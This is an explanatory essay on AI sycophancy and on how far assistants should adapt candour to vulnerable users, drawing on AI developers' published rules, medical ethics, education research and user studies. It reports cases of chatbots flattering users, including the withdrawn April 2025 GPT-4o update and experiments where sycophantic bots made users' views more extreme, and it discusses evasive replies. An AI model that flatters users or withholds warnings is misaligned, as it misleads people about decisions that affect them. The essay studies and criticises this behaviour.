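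According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may adapt its tone to hints in the conversation, but should change how truthful or objective it is only if the user explicitly asks. If a user mentions being lonely, the model may use a gentler tone but shouldn't change the facts it gives. OpenAI's reason is that users should be able to see any change in truthfulness or objectivity.

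These rules come closest to keeping the verdict fixed and varying the tone, although OpenAI also uses parts of the other positions. It requires more caution and clearer statements of uncertainty when the stakes are high. A user can override the default of avoiding sycophancy, for example by asking for uncritical praise of a poem, but not the ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, which depends on signs of vulnerability in the conversation.

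Other parts of the October 2025 text could make a model less candid. OpenAI wanted models to give information on legal, medical and financial matters but leave definitive advice to professionals. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and the model doesn't say yes or no, though it mentions that index funds suit most people better. In another, the model tells a user who asks whether to leave her boyfriend that only she can decide. This respects the user's freedom, but it would be evasive and sycophantic to respond the same way to an obviously ruinous plan.

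#### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments, which are putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging support from people offline, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults", and being transparent. The model must refuse to help a teenager conceal harm and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk.

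The rules OpenAI added in August 2026 also limit how close the chatbot may seem to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) bars it from encouraging emotional dependence, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes the company as saying the model shouldn't call itself a friend. If a pupil asks for a quick homework answer, the model can lead them through the steps instead. OpenAI therefore adjusts its safety rules to the user's inferred age, but its general rules on candour still apply, so a teenager's bad plan should get the same verdict as an adult's.

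#### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame it with compassion, but it may not mislead people, even with a white lie. It should also generally avoid deliberate vagueness, a rule that directly covers evasive sycophancy.

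Anthropic's approach, like OpenAI's, is closest to giving every user the same verdict while varying the tone. Anthropic also lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback. When a legal activity endangers only the user, it says Claude should weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Claude should also adapt to signs that a user is a minor, but not guess someone's age from inconclusive evidence.

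#### Rules and behaviour

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour the company expects them to reach within about three months. OpenAI's own tests show broad improvement over successive models, though the company attributes a small part of this gain to judging older models by rules written after their release.

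### How doctors, teachers and clinicians do it

Doctors once thought that protecting patients meant hiding the truth from them. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues found in a similar survey that 97% preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors cared about their patients but believed that the truth would take away hope, much as a developer might believe that a lonely user needs agreement.

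Doctors often learn to give bad news using SPIKES, a protocol that Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000. The doctor finds a private place, asks what the patient already understands, and asks how much they want to know. The doctor then warns that bad news is coming, gives it in small pieces and plain words, responds to the patient's feelings, and agrees with them on what to do next. The patient's wishes affect the pace and amount of detail, but not the diagnosis. SPIKES is based more on clinical experience than on trials showing that patients do better.

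The law allows doctors to withhold information only in narrow circumstances. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, believing that women who heard about this risk would choose a caesarean. The baby was left severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that they should know this particular patient would think significant. They may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice they consider unwise.

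In medicine, the more a doctor knows about a patient, the more the doctor usually has to tell them. A doctor should tell a pianist about a small risk of nerve damage in the hand that another patient might not care about. By the same reasoning, an assistant that remembers a user's heart condition or debts has more to warn them about.

Gentleness is also safer for doctors because they can see when a patient has stopped listening and return to the subject the next morning. An assistant usually can't start the next conversation, so a criticism it postpones may never reach the user.

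#### Correcting beginners

Teachers have to correct beginners without making them give up. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined several hundred comparisons and found that feedback improved performance on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Feedback tended to help less when it directed attention to the person instead of the task. This is a reason to avoid praise such as "you're clearly gifted" as well as insults.

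An experiment by David Yeager, Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues (2014) came close to directly testing the effect of changing the tone of criticism but not the verdict. Teachers wrote critical comments on essays by US seventh-graders, and the researchers attached one of two notes without changing the comments. One note said only that the comments were feedback, while the other said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them. Among Black pupils, about 17% of those who received the first note chose to revise their essays, compared with about 70% of those who received the second. Only 44 pupils took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

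Beginners may also need a different balance of praise and criticism. Stacey Finkelstein and Ayelet Fishbach found in 2012 that as people gained expertise, they sought more negative feedback and responded to it more. This is a reason to tell a new programmer which parts of the code work before explaining the bug, but it doesn't justify leaving out the bug.

#### Responding to delusions

Clinicians generally try neither to endorse a delusion nor to argue with it. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist asks how the person came to the belief, what else could explain the same events, and what they would expect to see if it were false. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues (2014) combined trials of the therapy and found a small beneficial effect on symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. The effect was smaller still in trials whose assessors didn't know who had received the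 therapy.

OpenAI's October 2025 examples resemble this method. The questions and referrals in the approved replies change when a user shows signs of vulnerability. One user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no distress. The approved reply mentions that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, then asks about times when the newscasters said nothing related. A second user says much the same but is becoming stressed. The approved reply to this user suggests talking to a clinician or a trusted person, and OpenAI marks down the exploratory reply it approved for the first user.

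Neither approved reply tells the user that newscasters can't read minds. A therapist can leave that unsaid at a first meeting because more sessions will follow, but a chatbot may get to reply on the subject only once. The approved reply to the calm user begins by remarking on the "strong link" the user has noticed, which someone with a delusion could take as agreement. OpenAI's later example reply, to a user who feared that aircraft were stealing their thoughts, is better on this point because it combines sympathy with a plain denial. In August 2026 the company also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

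### One plan from four people

Suppose four people each tell an assistant that they are leaving their job to trade their savings full time, and ask what it thinks. A candid answer should start with how such plans usually turn out. Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti followed people who began day trading Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and about 1% earned more than the minimum wage. Slower kinds of trading have better odds, but few people make a living from them either.

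All four people are invented. The experienced investor has $400,000 and ten years of trading records. The novice has $60,000. The 16-year-old has $4,000 from a weekend job and lives with her parents. The fourth person also has $60,000, but has barely slept for three nights, says they have "solved" the market, and plans to quit their job today. The three adults each spend $40,000 a year.

| | Verdict | Tone | Questions | Referral |
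|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced investor | Probably unwise, but possible if the records show steady profits after costs | Direct and technical | Did you beat an index fund after costs and tax? At what loss would you stop? | A tax adviser |
| Novice | A bad plan that will probably use up the savings | Plain and friendly, without jargon | How long could you live without income? Could you test this with a small sum and keep the job? | A regulated financial adviser before resigning |
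| 16-year-old | A bad way to earn a living, and much worse if it means leaving school | Respectful, with real interest in what she has learned | Whose account would you use? Do your parents know? Would you stay at school? | A parent or teacher, and a practice account without real money |
| Person who seems manic | As bad as the novice's plan, and nothing should be signed or moved today | Calm and brief, without excitement or argument | How much have you slept? Has this happened before? Is someone with you? | A doctor or crisis service today, and someone they trust |

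The first two verdicts differ because the users' finances differ. To cover living costs without touching the original savings, the investor needs a return of 10% a year before tax, while the novice needs 67%. The investor also has records as evidence, and the novice doesn't. An assistant could reach both verdicts while being equally candid with each user.

The novice and the person who seems manic have the same finances, so they should get the same assessment of the plan, but what the assistant does next should differ. If the novice hears the assessment and still wants help with a resignation letter, the assistant should write it, because the job and the money are his. It shouldn't write the letter for someone who seems manic and wants to send it within the hour. In a similar example from October 2025, a user who hasn't slept for two nights asks for flights to Iceland the next day to "connect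 the final dots". In OpenAI's approved reply, the assistant encourages rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts, and doesn't supply the flights.

The 16-year-old is the youngest of the four, but she can lose at most $4,000 by trading, and in the United States an adult would normally have to control her account. Leaving school would harm her far more. An assistant focused on keeping her away from financial content could miss that part of her plan.

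#### How the five positions do

Equal candour gives the investor and the novice good answers. It works poorly for the person who seems manic if the assistant follows a fixed script, because a page of statistics about traders may only provoke an argument. Varying the tone helps, but a calm voice isn't enough if the assistant then drafts the letter. Both positions cover only what the assistant should tell the user, not what it should do.

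An assistant that bases its scrutiny on the stakes can discover a user's vulnerability without trying to infer it. It would ask all three adults when they plan to resign and what they will live on. The investor has a prepared answer, and the novice may realise that he doesn't. Someone in a manic episode might reply that they resigned at four that morning, and the assistant would learn more from that than from a guess based on writing style.

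Adapting to inferred vulnerability works best for users who are in crisis and worst for those the assistant misreads. An excited investor who writes late at night in capital letters might be mistaken for someone in crisis, and any detector of a rare crisis produces many false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the assistant responds. If it only adds questions, a pause and a referral, the investor has to take a minute to explain that he slept well. If it also removes criticism, he misses the warning about his plan. This is a good reason for assistants to add protections when they infer vulnerability, but never to leave criticism out of their assessment.

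Letting users set the level of candour suits the investor, who may well ask for the harshest possible critique, but not the fourth person, who might instruct the assistant to "just believe in me". A sensible limit is to let users make the assistant blunter or gentler but not switch off warnings about serious and irreversible loss.

### Paternalism and unequal treatment

Telling an adult that their plan for their savings is bad leaves the choice with them. Hiding that assessment is more paternalistic, because the assistant then decides what they can bear to know. The objection that an assistant has no business judging how adults use their own savings is stronger against refusing to write the letter.

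John Stuart Mill's classic answer in *On Liberty* (1859) is that an official may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows about the danger, Mill leaves the choice to him unless his state of mind prevents him from reflecting. Joel Feinberg later developed this into "soft paternalism", which permits interference when a choice isn't really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is.

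By this standard, an assistant may delay helping with a resignation letter for someone who seems manic, but it can't keep refusing to help a calm novice who understands the odds. The justification is weaker when the assistant is less certain, so weak signs of mania support only a short delay.

Unequal treatment is a more serious problem when an assistant softens its candour for some users than when it asks them extra questions. In a 1998 experiment, Kent Harber asked white American students to comment on a poorly written essay. When they believed the writer was Black, they were more lenient about its content but not its grammar. They may have meant to be kind or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but in either case a Black student would have received less help to improve.

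An assistant that withholds criticism from people it classes as fragile could do so to millions of users. The harm would be hard to detect, because users don't see the criticism that others receive. Users can see additional questions and object to them, but the questions can still be insulting if they depend on the user's age or sex rather than the size of the decision.

### Comfort, and candour that drives people away

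Some users want sympathy and haven't asked for an assessment. In OpenAI's example of a user who is lonely one evening, the model asks what would help most. An assistant could ask other distressed users the same question, and hold back any criticism until the user asks for it or is about to act on a mistake.

Whether an assistant can acceptably stay silent depends on whether the information could still prevent serious harm. Someone who describes a dead parent's final weeks doesn't need to hear which treatment might have worked better. But a user who mentions in passing that they have stopped taking epilepsy medication needs to hear that this is dangerous, even if they didn't ask.

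Candour can also hurt, especially when a model is blunter than honesty requires. A person who calls himself a failure and is thinking about suicide doesn't need an even-handed list of his failings. An honest assistant can dispute the hopeless conclusion he has drawn from them without pretending that he has made no mistakes. OpenAI's guidance on mental health rules out "unrealistic reassurances" as well as judgement and dismissiveness.

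Users may also leave a candid assistant for one that flatters them. Suppose, for illustration, that users make a bad decision in 30% of cases with today's assistant, 20% with a candid version and 40% with a more flattering rival. If a quarter of users switch from the candid version to the rival, the overall rate is 25% (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40%). Candour still lowers the overall rate unless at least half of them switch. However, this average could understate the harm if the users who left were mostly those in a manic or delusional state. For them, keeping the conversation going may matter more than stating every criticism in the first reply.

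### What users think of flattery

Many users object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments by 54,014 users of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from July to December 2025. The study estimates that serious concerns about flattery appeared in about 9.5% of the discussion and fears of addiction in 1.4%. These figures are rough because the researchers counted words from prepared lists. People who post about flattery on such a forum are also unlikely to be typical users.

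Some users found flattery only irritating, such as praise for a question before every answer. Others tested ChatGPT for it. One person proposed deliberately weak start-up ideas, which it supported anyway. Others compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or pretended to be somebody else. Users also tried to choose how candid the model was, for example by telling it to play a critical character.

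Users' impressions weren't always reliable. One user remembered the GPT-4o of April 2025 as objective and thought the flattery began after May, although OpenAI had withdrawn the version most notorious for flattery in April.

Not everyone with a mental health problem wanted affirmation. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave them statistics about illnesses without question, which kept the anxiety going. The anxiety was the reason this user wanted more resistance, and an assistant that inferred it and became more agreeable would have made things worse.

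### Tests of reducing flattery while keeping warmth

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 people. Flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for the validation. A developer might therefore restore the missing facts and keep the warmth without losing much of what users like.

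However, the participants tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as biased, so they might distrust a candid assistant even while benefiting from it. A friendly manner may reduce this distrust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* cites experiments in which flattery reduced trust in chatbots that were already friendly, because it made them seem insincere. If so, a friendly assistant gains little by also agreeing with users.

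Some remedies for flattery don't require changing the model's tone. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Ask don't tell* (Dubois and colleagues, 2026) that models flattered less in reply to questions than to statements. Having the model turn a user's statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, the model would turn "My brother was wrong to skip the funeral" into "Was the brother wrong to skip the funeral?", and it can still answer kindly. The method needs no information about the user, so it would give everyone the same protection.

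The largest test so far of a less flattering assistant came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This suggests that a developer can restore some warmth without restoring the flattery, although OpenAI published few details of the tests. In January 2026 it also made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. By then, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emoji in a menu, which lets them change its tone without changing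 its assessments.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most people had apparently accepted its replacements. But the figure understates attachment to the model because free users could not select it, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI didn't report how many of them were lonely or unwell, or whether they moved to a newer model or to another company's chatbot.
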